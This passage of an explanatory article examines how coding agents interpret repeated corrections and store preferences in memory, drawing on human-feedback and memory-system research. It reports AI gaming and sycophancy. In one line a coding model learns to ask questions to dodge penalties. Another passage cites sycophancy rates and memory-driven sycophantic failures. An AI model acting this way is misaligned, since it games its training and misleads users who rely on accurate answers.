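The error is using the 0.6, which applied to an agent that forgets between sessions. Once the agent complies, the developer's silence is no longer evidence that the preference has lapsed. It may even be evidence that the preference still holds, because a developer who now wanted comments might ask for them. That evidence is probably weak, since a developer who no longer cared either way would also say nothing.

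What silence means also depends on the person. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, asked people to train virtual agents and modelled how often they would give no feedback. In their model, a trainer stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action they consider correct and μ₋ after one they consider wrong. They misjudge the action with probability ε. The chance of silence is therefore

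after a correct action: (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

after a wrong action: εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose a trainer nearly always rewards good actions but rarely punishes bad ones, with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. Silence then has a probability of 0.18 after a correct action and 0.82 after a wrong one, so it suggests a mistake. If the trainer instead usually punishes bad actions but rarely rewards good ones, the two probabilities swap and silence suggests approval. If the trainer responds equally often to good and bad actions, silence is not evidence either way.

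Of the 227 training sessions that Loftin and colleagues classified, 125 focused on rewards and only 6 on punishments. In 93 the trainers usually gave both, and in 3 they rarely gave either. Developers at work probably lean more towards punishment than these volunteers did, since few people thank a coding agent for leaving out comments. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) explains that some methods for learning from human interventions assume the system is performing acceptably whenever the human doesn't step in. This assumption is safest for a coding agent when the developer has had a chance to see the work. A developer who says nothing about a function full of comments may not have read it, or may have given up complaining.

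### Feedback depends on what the learner usually does

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people can praise or punish the same action depending on what came before it. They recruited participants online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and it behaved that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but slow route. Participants rated each step from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous reward).

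People who had been training a bad dog gave the first step of that last round an average reward of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from those with an alright dog and −10.8 from those with a good one. Only the difference between the bad dog and the other two was statistically significant. People rewarded the slow route from the bad dog because it was an improvement, but it was worse than what the good dog had done before.

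MacGlashan and colleagues describe such feedback with a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is how well things should turn out if the learner takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V is how well they should turn out if it behaves as usual from the start. As a good action becomes a habit, V rises to equal Q, and the advantage, Q minus V, falls to zero. This would explain why trainers give less feedback as a learner improves, though fatigue may also contribute.

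An algorithm that ignores this can unlearn what it has been taught. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot with TAMER, an earlier method that treats each piece of feedback as an example of the action's true value. They gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it one reward. The robot then moved forward, because one reward was weaker than the earlier burst and TAMER had lowered its estimate of the value of staying. COACH, the algorithm MacGlashan and colleagues developed, treats feedback as an advantage, so any reward for staying makes the robot more likely to stay.

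A coding agent could make TAMER's mistake by judging how strong a preference is from how forceful the latest message is. If a user writes "DON'T ADD COMMENTS" and then a polite "no comments, please" the following week, the second message would seem to express a weaker preference, although it is stronger evidence of a lasting one. Feedback on the code itself can seem contradictory for the same reason. A developer may write "much better" when an agent goes from twenty comments to two, then complain about two comments after a month of code with none.

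### Corrections that the agent cannot explain

The calculation for cases A and B assumed that the agent understood what the developer meant by "comments". Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied what happens when a system's model leaves out what a person cares about. A robot arm was carrying a cup at the wrong angle, and people pushed the arm to keep the cup upright. The robot's model included the cup's distance from the table but not its angle. Because the pushes also changed the cup's height, a robot with a fixed β kept revising its estimate of how close to the table people wanted the cup, and its movements became erratic.

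A better robot estimates β separately for each push. It compares the push, u, with the gentlest push, u*, that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push and λ is the weight given to effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will push the arm roughly straight down, which makes u close to u* and β large. A push that turns the cup upright is an inefficient way to lower it, so β is small. The robot then concludes that its model can't explain the push and hardly changes its estimate.

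Bobu and colleagues tested both robots with 12 people. When the model included the relevant feature, the two performed about equally well. When it didn't, the robot that estimated β made significantly smaller errors, and participants noticed less unintended learning. But participants reported no significant difference in how well the robots understood them or did the task as they wanted. Discounting the pushes as noise kept the robot from drawing a false conclusion from them, but without the missing feature it could not learn what the person wanted, so it would still tilt the cup next time and the person would have to push again.

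In Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues' *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot treats a low β as a sign that it is missing a feature, and asks the person to teach it. For example, after pushing the arm away from a laptop, the person moves it from above the laptop to a comfortable distance several times, in different directions. A neural network learns the new feature from these movements. The robot then uses the original push, which it can now interpret, to update its estimate of what the person wants.

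In three tests on a real robot arm, this produced more accurate estimates of the intended goal than learning from complete demonstrations. Twelve users with technical backgrounds also taught a simulated robot features that were much closer to the experts' versions than to random ones, but the researchers told them which features to teach. In practice, people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tests whether it helps if the robot first explains in words which feature it is unsure about.

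Neither method works if the robot finds a plausible wrong explanation. In another of Bobu and Bajcsy's experiments, people moved a cup while keeping it away from their bodies, a feature missing from the robot's model. Some participants' movements also avoided a laptop, which was in the model, so the robot confidently concluded that they were protecting the laptop. Its confidence fell when it considered these movements together with those of other participants, whose routes ignored the laptop.

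Similarly, suppose a coding agent told not to include comments removes every line that starts with a comment symbol but leaves the docstrings, the text describing what each function does. The developer, who counts docstrings as comments, says "I said no comments". The agent finds none and might dismiss the message as a mistake or an outburst. If the agent removes the docstrings and the developer still objects, perhaps because the program prints explanatory messages as it runs, the agent can rule out another interpretation. These repeats give little evidence about how long the preference will last, but they help the agent work out what the developer means because each follows a different attempt.

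## Responding to a repeat: repair, ask or hold firm

When a developer types "DON'T ADD COMMENTS" for the third time, the agent should remove the comments first and then decide whether to store a rule. The developer may dislike all comments or may just be preparing a slide, but either way wants this function without them. Removing them affects only the current code, whereas a stored rule would also affect later sessions.

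The repair should be as narrow as the complaint, so the agent should remove the comments it has just written and leave those that colleagues wrote. The agent should also use a different method from the attempts that failed. If it has read the instruction twice and added comments both times, it could search its finished code for comment symbols before replying. If it finds none and the developer still objects, they probably mean something else by "comments". The agent should ask what they mean before trying again, since the next attempt is otherwise likely to fail too.

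### Apologies and rephrased questions

The wording of a system's reply can also affect what the user does next. *The Impact of Response Wording in Error Correction Subdialogs* (Goldberg, Ostendorf and Kirchhoff, 2003) analysed 664 telephone calls in which 72 paid users tried to arrange trips with nine automated systems. In one call, a user kept answering "the Bahamas" while the system kept asking for the destination. The system then asked which city in Nevada the user wanted, and finally returned to its original guess, Dhaka. Almost a quarter of the 12,004 user utterances answered a question that the system had just repeated.

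The researchers sorted these repeated questions by wording. Some systems repeated the question word for word, while others rephrased it, repeated part of it or simply said they hadn't understood. Some also apologised.

Callers sounded frustrated significantly less often after an apology. They also sounded frustrated less often after a rephrased or shortened question than after an exact repeat. The system's wording seemed to influence the callers' wording too. They reworded their answers 69% of the time after an exact repeat, 79% after a rephrased question and 84% after a message that the system hadn't understood.

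The systems recognised reworded answers significantly better than word-for-word repeats. Tone of voice may explain part of this, since callers sounded frustrated in 34% of exact repeats and 24% of reworded answers, and most of the systems had more trouble with frustrated speech. Exaggeratedly clear speech significantly harmed recognition in only one of the eight systems tested for it.

Apologies were associated with better recognition only when the system also rephrased its question. When the system apologised and then repeated itself exactly, recognition was worse than when it repeated itself exactly without apologising. The researchers couldn't explain this result.

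This evidence is observational. Each system's designers chose its wording and all its other features, so the apologetic systems may have had other advantages. Goldberg and colleagues point out that these systems varied widely in accuracy, which makes it less likely that apologies were just a feature of the better systems.

Coding agents don't need users to speak more recognisably, so that benefit of rephrasing doesn't apply to them. But an agent that apologises and then returns the same commented code behaves much like the systems that apologised and repeated themselves. After repeated failures, frustration was also significantly more common at the fourth attempt than at the first. Getting the code right on the third attempt would probably improve the developer's mood more than any wording of the agent's reply.

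### Store, ignore or ask

Once the code is right, the agent can store the instruction as a standing rule, leave it unsaved, or ask the developer. Suppose a wrongly stored rule does 4 units of harm, a missed preference does 1 and a question does 0.3. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. The wrong rule does the most harm because it can spoil work without anyone noticing why.

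If p is the probability that the preference is durable, the expected costs are:

storing: 4(1 − p)

leaving it unsaved: p

asking: 0.3

Using the probabilities calculated earlier for cases A and B gives:

| | Store | Leave unsaved | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A (p = 0.35) | 2.60 | 0.35 | **0.30** |
| Case B (p = 0.94) | **0.24** | 0.94 | 0.30 |

Asking has the lowest expected loss in case A, and storing has the lowest in case B, each by a small margin. The possibility that the developer in case B had been working on the same slides for two weeks could lower the probability to 0.76. Storing would then have an expected loss of 0.96, and the agent should ask.

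More generally, let W be the loss from a wrong rule, M the loss from a missed preference and Q the loss from asking a question. The agent should leave the instruction unsaved when p is below Q/M, store it when p is above 1 − Q/W, and ask when p is in between. If Q is greater than WM/(W + M), which is 0.8 here, there is no middle range and the agent should never ask.

| Change in costs | Leave unsaved below | Store above | Case A | Case B |
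|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.925 | Ask | Store |
| Question costs 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.875 | Leave unsaved | Store |
| Question costs 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.975 | Ask | Ask |
| Wrong rule costs 10 | 0.30 | 0.97 | Ask | Ask |
| Wrong rule costs 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Ask | Store |
| Missed preference costs 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.925 | Leave unsaved | Store |

The penalty for asking a question depends heavily on when the agent asks it. A developer who has just typed an instruction in capitals wants working code, and a question about their general tastes gets in the way. If that raises the penalty to 0.5, the agent in case A should say nothing about the future for now.

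An angry user may also give a less reliable answer. Suppose one in ten developers with a temporary wish would reply "yes, always" out of anger. In case A, this adds 0.1 × 0.65 × 4 = 0.26 to the expected loss from asking, for a total of 0.56, so leaving the instruction unsaved again has the lower expected loss. The non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues describe are a related problem, because a developer who has never thought about comments in general may make up an answer on the spot.

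The agent can avoid much of this by waiting until the developer has accepted the code. It could then ask below its finished work, "Should I leave comments out of the rest of this project too?" The question covers both scope and duration, and the developer can ignore it without delaying anything. Waiting for a later session may also give the agent more evidence without its having to ask. If the developer in case A brings up comments again the following week, the probability of a durable preference rises from 0.35 to 0.76, and a question is then clearly worthwhile.

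Current coding agents rarely ask for clarification, so most could do it more often without overdoing it. But the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of its judgement, since at least one coding model learned to ask questions to avoid penalties.

### What assistants save

An instruction can enter an agent's memory because the user asks the agent to save it, because the agent infers that it will matter later, or because the user writes it into an instruction file. Claude Code allows all three. Anthropic advises adding a rule when the agent makes the same mistake twice. This advice is more reasonable when the user decides whether to add the rule, because users usually know whether they will want something next week. Given the calculation for case A, it looks reckless for an agent to apply the same test on its own.

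Even correct rules have a drawback, because each one adds to the text the model must take into account. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their prompts and AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, to avoid giving the model too much. The calculation above ignores this drawback.

The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its GPT models should behave, has a new section on using memories and other context. The German site KIberblick reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) that GPT should not treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user describes it that way. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, GPT should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check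 with the user if a payee's bank details have changed.

Another principle conflicts with the first. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), GPT should carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations so that users don't have to repeat them. The messages in case A are requests made in one context, but they are also corrections. A model that followed only the first principle would forget them, while one that followed only the second might apply them to the beginner's tutorial months later. When it is unclear whether a correction should carry over, asking the user is sensible and agrees with the calculation.

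In case B, the developer never said the instruction was permanent, so on a strict reading GPT should ask before treating it as a lasting preference, even after three sessions. With the original costs, asking is only 0.06 worse than storing (0.30 versus 0.24).

OpenAI also wants GPT to distinguish what users have said from what it has inferred. "Asked for no comments in three sessions" is a record of what happened, while "dislikes comments" is a conclusion that might be wrong. KIberblick adds that an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction with the same or higher authority. A developer who asks for a commented tutorial should therefore get one, even if GPT has wrongly inferred that they dislike comments. The rule doesn't help a developer who doesn't ask because they assume any tutorial will have comments.

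Users can correct a memory only if they can find out what is in it. Claude Code keeps its memory in text files, so a developer who wonders why the comments have vanished can find the rule and delete it. Under the Model Spec, GPT should give full and accurate answers about how it used context, and should not claim without grounds to have saved, deleted or forgotten something. Even so, users can check a file more easily than a model's account of its own memory.

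These describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. In tests against an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI measured compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These scores cover the whole document, so they don't show how well these models handle a repeated correction.

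### Instructions as evidence of what people value

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, but OpenAI also wants models to understand the intentions behind them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against following instructions only literally and against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An agent that deletes every comment symbol but keeps the docstrings may be reading the instruction too literally. An agent that concludes the developer hates documentation, and deletes the project's user guide, is deciding for itself what the developer wants.

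The same passage allows GPT to consider what a user might want after more thought and to raise it with them. But GPT should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision they have already made.

In one of OpenAI's examples, described by 日本時事新聞, a user's lasting wish conflicts with a new one. The user once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse, but now wants to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts both simply placing the order and flatly refusing as violations. GPT should instead ask whether the user means to make an exception or would rather wait before deciding. If the user then repeats the order, that answers the question, and asking again would only get in the user's way.

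Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and says Anthropic's equivalent, its constitution for Claude, places more emphasis on character and virtue. He complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that several principles already support, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Case A is difficult because the principles about one-off requests and carrying over corrections seem to conflict.

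### Repeated claims

Developers are the authority on whether they want comments in their code, but not on what the code does. Python's sorted() function returns a new list and leaves the original unchanged. If a developer insists three times that it changes the original, the last time in capitals, the agent can be surer that the developer believes this, but the repetition doesn't make it true.

The agent should still check the first objection properly. Models make mistakes, and Shao and colleagues found that correcting their factual errors usually helps. Here the agent can run two lines of code and look at the result.

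Suppose that after this check, the agent gives the developer a 5% chance of being right, perhaps because something in the project has replaced the standard function. People who are sure of a claim tend to repeat it whether or not it is true. If the developer would repeat it with probability 0.8 if right and 0.7 if wrong, each repeat has a likelihood ratio of 1.14, and two repeats raise the probability from 5% to only about 6%. Suppose the developer instead pastes output in which the list has changed. If such output would appear 90% of the time when the developer is right and 2% when they are wrong, the ratio is 45, and the probability rises from 5% to 70%. The agent should then investigate the project instead of defending its answer.

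OpenAI makes a similar distinction between wishes and facts. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it says that a model may adapt its tone and style to hints from the user, but should depart from its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only if explicitly told to. The October version keeps this approach. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask GPT to take a particular perspective, but GPT should not assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it. GPT can therefore make the strongest case for a view when a user asks for it, but should not treat three angry statements of that view as such a request.

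Models sometimes tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In May 2026 the developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog an Anthropic study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, both exceptions to the general pattern. Neither subject offers a quick test like running two lines of code, so a model has less to support its answer if the user disagrees. But the figures don't measure how often Claude gave up a correct answer because someone kept objecting.

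A test of how models respond to objections would need to count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the user objects to every answer. If the model backs down half the time regardless of who is right, it will abandon 45 correct answers and withdraw 5 incorrect ones. A model that never backs down would keep all 90 correct answers, but also all 10 mistakes. A test that only measured how few answers each model changed would give the second model a perfect score.

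Many messages combine a claim with a request, as in "sorted() changes the list, so delete that extra line." The agent can delete the line, because the code belongs to the developer, and point out once that the original list will now stay unsorted. If the developer disputes this, showing them the output will probably work better than repeating the explanation. If they tell the agent to stop bringing it up, it can stop without pretending to agree.

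## Keeping a lasting preference apart from the state of one session

A coding agent told "don't add comments" can apply the instruction to the current session, to everything the developer writes, or to some range of work in between. Like many recommender systems, some agent memory systems now separate lasting preferences from passing ones, either with numbers or with written notes.

### One vector that lasts and one that fades

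*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes VARS, a memory system that picks which of a user's stored preferences to give a language model before each reply. VARS adjusts two vectors, or lists of numbers, for each user and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

VARS first has a small language model read the last few messages and write down each preference as a condition and an action, such as "when coding, include type hints". It stores each preference as a card. On test examples that GPT-5.1 had labelled, the small model had a recall of 97.5% but a precision of only 37.7%. At those rates, a developer who expressed 39 preferences would end up with about 38 correct cards and 63 wrong ones. Hao and colleagues accept this because later steps should filter out the wrong cards.

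Cards for "global" preferences skip most of that filtering and go into every prompt, up to a limit of ten. VARS treats a preference as global if its condition contains a phrase such as "general", "always" or "any task", or if the condition is under three words long and mentions no particular subject. Annoyed users can easily trigger this rule. "You ALWAYS add comments, stop it" is a complaint about the agent's habits, but if the small model copies "always" into the condition, VARS will apply the instruction everywhere. "DON'T ADD COMMENTS" has no condition, so the small model has to supply one, and "general" would also make the preference global.

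Few people want the same style of code comments everywhere. One simulated user in the VARS tests, a senior engineer, wants comments explaining each block in snippets under 20 lines, but only docstrings and minimal comments in complete modules. A safer rule would have the agent check whether "always" describes what the user wants, as in "always use Python", or what the agent keeps doing. If the message follows a failure, the agent would ask the user whether the instruction is meant to last.

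For the remaining cards, VARS searches for up to 64 that relate to the user's latest message, and another model scores how relevant each one is. VARS then adds a bonus that depends on the user:

score = relevance + z·v

Here v is a list of 256 numbers that represents the card, and z is a list of the same length that represents the user. The bonus is high when a card resembles those that have worked well for this user before. The three cards with the highest scores go into the prompt.

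The user's list combines a long-term vector, L, and a short-term vector, S:

z = 2L + 5S

L starts at zero in the user's first session, and VARS never resets it. S returns to zero at the start of every session and loses a tenth of its value each turn.

VARS updates both vectors after reading the user's next message, which it converts into a reward, r, between −1 and 1. Words such as "incorrect" and "redo" lower the reward, while "thanks" and "continue" raise it. If the user changes the subject, VARS shrinks the reward because the message may have nothing to do with the last reply. Hao and colleagues want the reward to fall when users restate a preference, but the calculation checks only for listed words and changes of subject. "DON'T ADD COMMENTS" contains neither of the negative words they give as examples, and "continue" raises the reward even when it is only a routine command.

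The updates are

A = g(r − b)

change in L = 0.01 × A × (v_shown − v_expected)

change in S = 0.05 × A × (v_shown − v_expected)

new S = 0.9 × old S + change in S

The baseline, b, is a running average of this user's rewards, so a complaint counts for less if the user complains often. The gate, g, is VARS's estimate of how much its choice of cards was responsible for the outcome. v_shown is the average of the cards in the prompt, and v_expected is the average of all the candidates, weighted by how strongly the current scores favour each one. Both vectors move towards the cards VARS showed when A is positive and away from them when A is negative.

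A single message initially changes the scores 12.5 times as much through S as through L, because S has five times the learning rate and 2.5 times the weight. S would take 24 turns to fade enough for the two effects to be equal, but the test sessions lasted at most ten. L therefore matters mainly at the start of a new session, when S is zero.

### Who is to blame for a complaint?

A user may complain because VARS failed to find the right card or because the language model ignored it. Hao and colleagues chose the values of the gate by hand to reflect this:

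| User's next message | Did VARS find a relevant card? | Gate (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly negative | No | 0.9 |
| Strongly negative | Yes | 0.2 |
| Strongly positive | Yes | 0.6 |
| Strongly positive | No | 0.3 |
| Anything else | Either | 0.5 |

Suppose the developer in case A complains in words that VARS recognises, so r is −1, and the baseline is 0. If VARS found no relevant card, A is −0.9. If the "no comments" card was already in the prompt, A is −0.2, so the complaint changes the vectors less than a quarter as much.

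That reduces the error, but the update still goes in the wrong direction. A is negative, so VARS moves the vectors away from the cards it showed, including "no comments", which makes it slightly less likely to show that card next time. The developer is angry because the model broke the rule, so the sensible response is to make the rule more prominent or check the code against it.

L also can't distinguish case A from case B. Hao and colleagues show mathematically that L is the plain sum of all past updates, so three equal updates have the same effect on it whether they come within ten minutes or over two weeks. S will be gone by the next session, but every complaint that changed S also changed L.

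The gate keeps the vectors stable. When Hao and colleagues recalculated the updates from saved conversations without the gate, the long-term vectors became about five and a half times as long and pointed in quite different directions. Removing half of the negative keywords changed nothing. They interpret this as robustness, but it might only mean that the simulated users never typed the removed words.

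### What VARS improved

The tests used a benchmark that Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) introduced in *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*. A language model plays a user who works on problems with the agent and restates a preference whenever the agent breaks it. Hao and colleagues ran 60 simulated users, with an average of 43 preferences each, through 60 sessions of mathematics and coding. They compared VARS with several simpler kinds of memory:

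| Memory | Sessions that succeeded | Sessions that ran out of turns | Tokens typed by the user per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 194 |
| Summary written after each session | 54.4% | 28.8% | 208 |
| None | 54.3% | 29.2% | 233 |
| Card retrieval without user vectors | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188 |
| All cards in every prompt | 50.9% | 33.4% | 227 |

VARS did not significantly increase the success rate compared with session summaries (p = 0.276). It reduced timeouts (p = 0.046) and how much users typed (p = 0.021), but these p-values come from one-sided tests, which check only for an improvement. A two-sided test of the timeouts would give about 0.09, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Users restated their preferences about as often with VARS (0.186 per turn) as with summaries (0.175). VARS may therefore have shortened conversations without making the agent much better at following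 preferences.

If the long-term vectors captured what users wanted, users with similar preferences should have had similar vectors. The correlation between preference similarity and vector similarity was 0.040, which was not statistically significant. Pairs of users with the most similar preferences did have more similar vectors than pairs with the least similar preferences, but the average vector similarity was close to zero in both groups.

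The L vectors were also tiny, with an average length of 0.0033 after 60 sessions. If the card vectors have a length of about 1, as is common for embeddings, L would change a card's score by less than 0.01, which is unlikely to reorder many cards. The advantage over plain retrieval probably came mostly from something else, perhaps the short-term vector.

### Notes with evidence, scope and status

A vector makes it hard to tell why an agent has stopped writing comments. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses written records instead. Each record contains a claim about the user, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. The status is "active", "superseded" if a later preference has replaced it, or "retracted" if the user has asked the assistant to stop using it. For example, a record of an order for oat milk might have the scope "this delivery only", which preserves the details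 of the order without turning it into a general preference.

The system's name comes from habitus, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for lasting dispositions that people acquire through experience and that new experiences can revise. Lu and colleagues express this idea as an equation for updating a belief:

b_t(z_t) ∝ p(o_t | z_t) ∫ p(z_t | z_{t−1}) b_{t−1}(z_{t−1}) dz_{t−1}

Here z_t is what the user wants at time t, o_t is what the user has just said or done, and b_t gives the probability of each possible z_t. The integral adjusts the previous belief for the chance that the user's wants have changed since then. The equation then multiplies the resulting probability of each z_t by how likely o_t would be if that z_t were true. The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

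The earlier calculation for case B gave a 0.94 probability that the preference was durable, but it didn't account for the chance that the preference might later change. Suppose a durable preference has a 5% chance of lapsing each week. After one week, the probability is 0.94 × 0.95, or about 0.89. If the developer then restates the preference unprompted, the likelihood ratio of 6 raises it to 0.98. If the agent instead follows the rule and the developer says nothing for ten weeks, the probability falls to 0.56. This is because the evidence is older, not because the developer was silent, so the agent should check that the rule still holds before relying on it for something important.

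Lu and colleagues used the equation to decide what a record should contain, but HabitusMem doesn't calculate the probabilities in it. Instead, they trained a language model, which they call the writer, to produce the records. The writer reads the user's history and current request, and passes only the records relevant to that request to a separate agent. That agent needs no extra training, and it answers the user or carries out the task. The writer starts again from the original messages whenever the history or the request changes, so a bad record doesn't automatically carry over to the next session.

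Lu and colleagues trained the writer, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, in two stages. In the first, it learned the format from 1,598 sets of records that a DeepSeek model had written, then trained on 18,529 requests whose relevant preference was already known and came first in the correct answer. In the second, it continued this training and learned three more tasks: updating records as new messages arrive, choosing records for a question, and choosing them for an action such as an order, where a wrong address or quantity would spoil the result.

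The training may encourage the writer to overstate scope. In the examples with a known preference, the top record, which matters most for the request, always has the scope "always", and the writer sees narrower scopes only in the other records.

### Records for cases A and B

The table shows what a memory of this kind should contain after each case.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Wants no comments in this function | Wants no comments in code the agent writes |
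| Evidence | Asked once, then twice more within ten minutes because the agent kept adding comments | Asked in three sessions over two weeks, about different code, and the agent complied each time |
| Scope | This function only | Ordinary code, with no evidence yet about tutorials |
| Status | Active | Active |

HabitusMem's records give less detail about evidence. One record of a dog owner's favourite brand cites only messages 291, 296 and 299. In that format, cases A and B would both cite three message numbers, so the record also needs to include the timing of the messages and what the agent had just done.

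None of the three statuses means "finished", so the record for case A would stay active after the developer moved on. Only its scope prevents the agent from applying it to next week's code. If the developer asks for uncommented code again then, the writer can add a record with a wider scope and cite both occasions.

### Do the extra fields help?

Lu and colleagues tested HabitusMem on PersonaMem-v2, a set of 5,000 multiple-choice questions about which reply suits a particular user. With a large Qwen model as the agent, HabitusMem scored 53.7%, compared with 48.9% for the best of five other memory systems. With a DeepSeek model, it scored 48.4%, compared with 43.8% for the best alternative. Agents that read the user's whole history did better, at 56.9% and 52.7%, but had to read about 62 times as much text.

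HabitusMem was also tested on VitaBench 2.0, in which agents do tasks such as ordering deliveries and booking travel for simulated users. It had the highest average score of the memory systems with both agents tested. It was still unreliable, succeeding on all four attempts at only 13% of the tasks.

Most of HabitusMem's advantage on the multiple-choice questions came from learning to select information for the current request. When the writer wasn't given the request, accuracy fell to 40.0% with Qwen and 33.9% with DeepSeek. The evidence, scope and status fields contributed much less. A writer trained the same way to produce plain notes scored only 1.3 points lower with Qwen and 1.9 points lower with DeepSeek. On VitaBench, with Qwen as the agent, plain notes led to four successes out of four on 17.3% of tasks, a higher share than with HabitusMem.

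Lu and colleagues tested the fields directly by writing short conversations on ten topics and changing one fact at a time. The table shows how many of the ten answers were correct in the four hardest situations.

| Situation | Qwen | DeepSeek | Qwen with plain notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preference applies only with a partner, and the user is alone | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| A newer preference has replaced the old one | 9 | 9 | 8 |
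| The user has asked the assistant to forget the preference | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| The user bought the item as a gift | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The results for gifts are misleading. In one of those conversations, the user says they have got into jasmine tea, then buys some for their sister. An agent could reasonably suggest jasmine tea for the user later, but the test counts this as a mistake.

The writer recorded the user's request to forget a preference in all ten retraction cases, but the agents kept using the preference in most of them. DeepSeek also received correct information about scope and usually didn't apply it. Accurate records are therefore not enough, and a memory may need to withhold a preference that doesn't apply instead of passing it to the agent with a warning. But an agent that isn't given the request to forget can bring the subject up again by accident.

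### Learning only from reactions

Users often show how they want an agent to behave by objecting when it does something else. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemPABench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can learn from such reactions. It covers 14 aspects of how an assistant works with someone, such as the length of its replies and whether it asks before acting. Each user has one setting for work and one for personal life, which sometimes differ.

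The four simulated users are based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. Li and colleagues changed their names and surroundings so that models couldn't guess their preferences from knowing the shows. Each user had 99 sessions with the agent over four simulated months. The users could object to what the agent did, but automatic checks blocked any message that named the setting they wanted. The users also remembered earlier sessions, so they could become more insistent when the agent repeated a mistake. In five of the sessions, the user changed a preference because of the consequences of something the agent did.

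After all the sessions, the agent had to choose the right settings in new tasks. The table gives averages for four language models.

| Memory | Correct setting | Correct for both work and personal life, where they differ | Correct both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Retrieval of original messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
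| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| Notes file | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |

Choosing at random would have given 45.2% in the first column. The three systems that retrieve selected memories, including MemOS, did no better than using no memory. Li and colleagues checked what these systems gave the agent and found a usable preference in only 7 of 334 cases. The notes file, which the agent reads in full, provided a usable preference in 60 of 111 cases.

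In the two cases Li and colleagues traced in detail, the retrieval systems had stored the relevant information but failed to find it. In one, a user objected after the agent sent an unrequested reminder about work. When the agent later had to decide whether to send another, the system that searched the original messages found the reminder but not the objection. Such systems search for text that resembles the current task, and a complaint about the agent's behaviour may have little in common with that task. They could also miss the instruction "no comments", which doesn't resemble a request for a function that sorts dates.

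The notes file solved this problem but created another. When a user's settings for work and personal life differed, the agent carried one of them over to the other context 26.9% of the time. One user, in a personal session, asked the agent to handle one task at a time. The agent saved this under a heading for general rules, and three of the four models then consistently applied it at work, where the user wanted related tasks grouped together. A note from case A could affect a beginner's tutorial in the same way.

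Reading every note may also stop working as the number of notes grows. In the VARS tests, agents that saw all the extracted cards succeeded less often than agents with no memory. Those cards included many errors, though, so this is not a fair test of a well-kept file.

Li and colleagues also told the agents the correct setting outright. The agents then selected it almost every time but didn't always follow it. For five of the settings, including short replies and hidden reasoning, only 60% of correct selections led to satisfactory behaviour, compared with 95% for the others. One agent chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) similarly found that 16 systems, tested on 1,000 preferences, could often recall what a user preferred without acting on it. They had particular trouble with preferences about health and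 emotions.

### Preferences in the wrong place

An agent can apply an accurate memory too widely. *OP-Bench* (2026) argues that many benchmarks miss this problem because they reward agents for using what they remember, whether or not it helps the user. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), agents let truthful memories from ordinary conversations influence unrelated tasks, including the details they entered when using software tools. Sycophantic failures rose from 19.3% without memory to between 37.5% and 44.9% with it. The paper suggests that agents treat a user's stored beliefs as preferences to satisfy. A note that a developer thinks Python's sorted() changes the original list could therefore do more harm than the argument that led to it, because the agent would see the note every time the subject came up.

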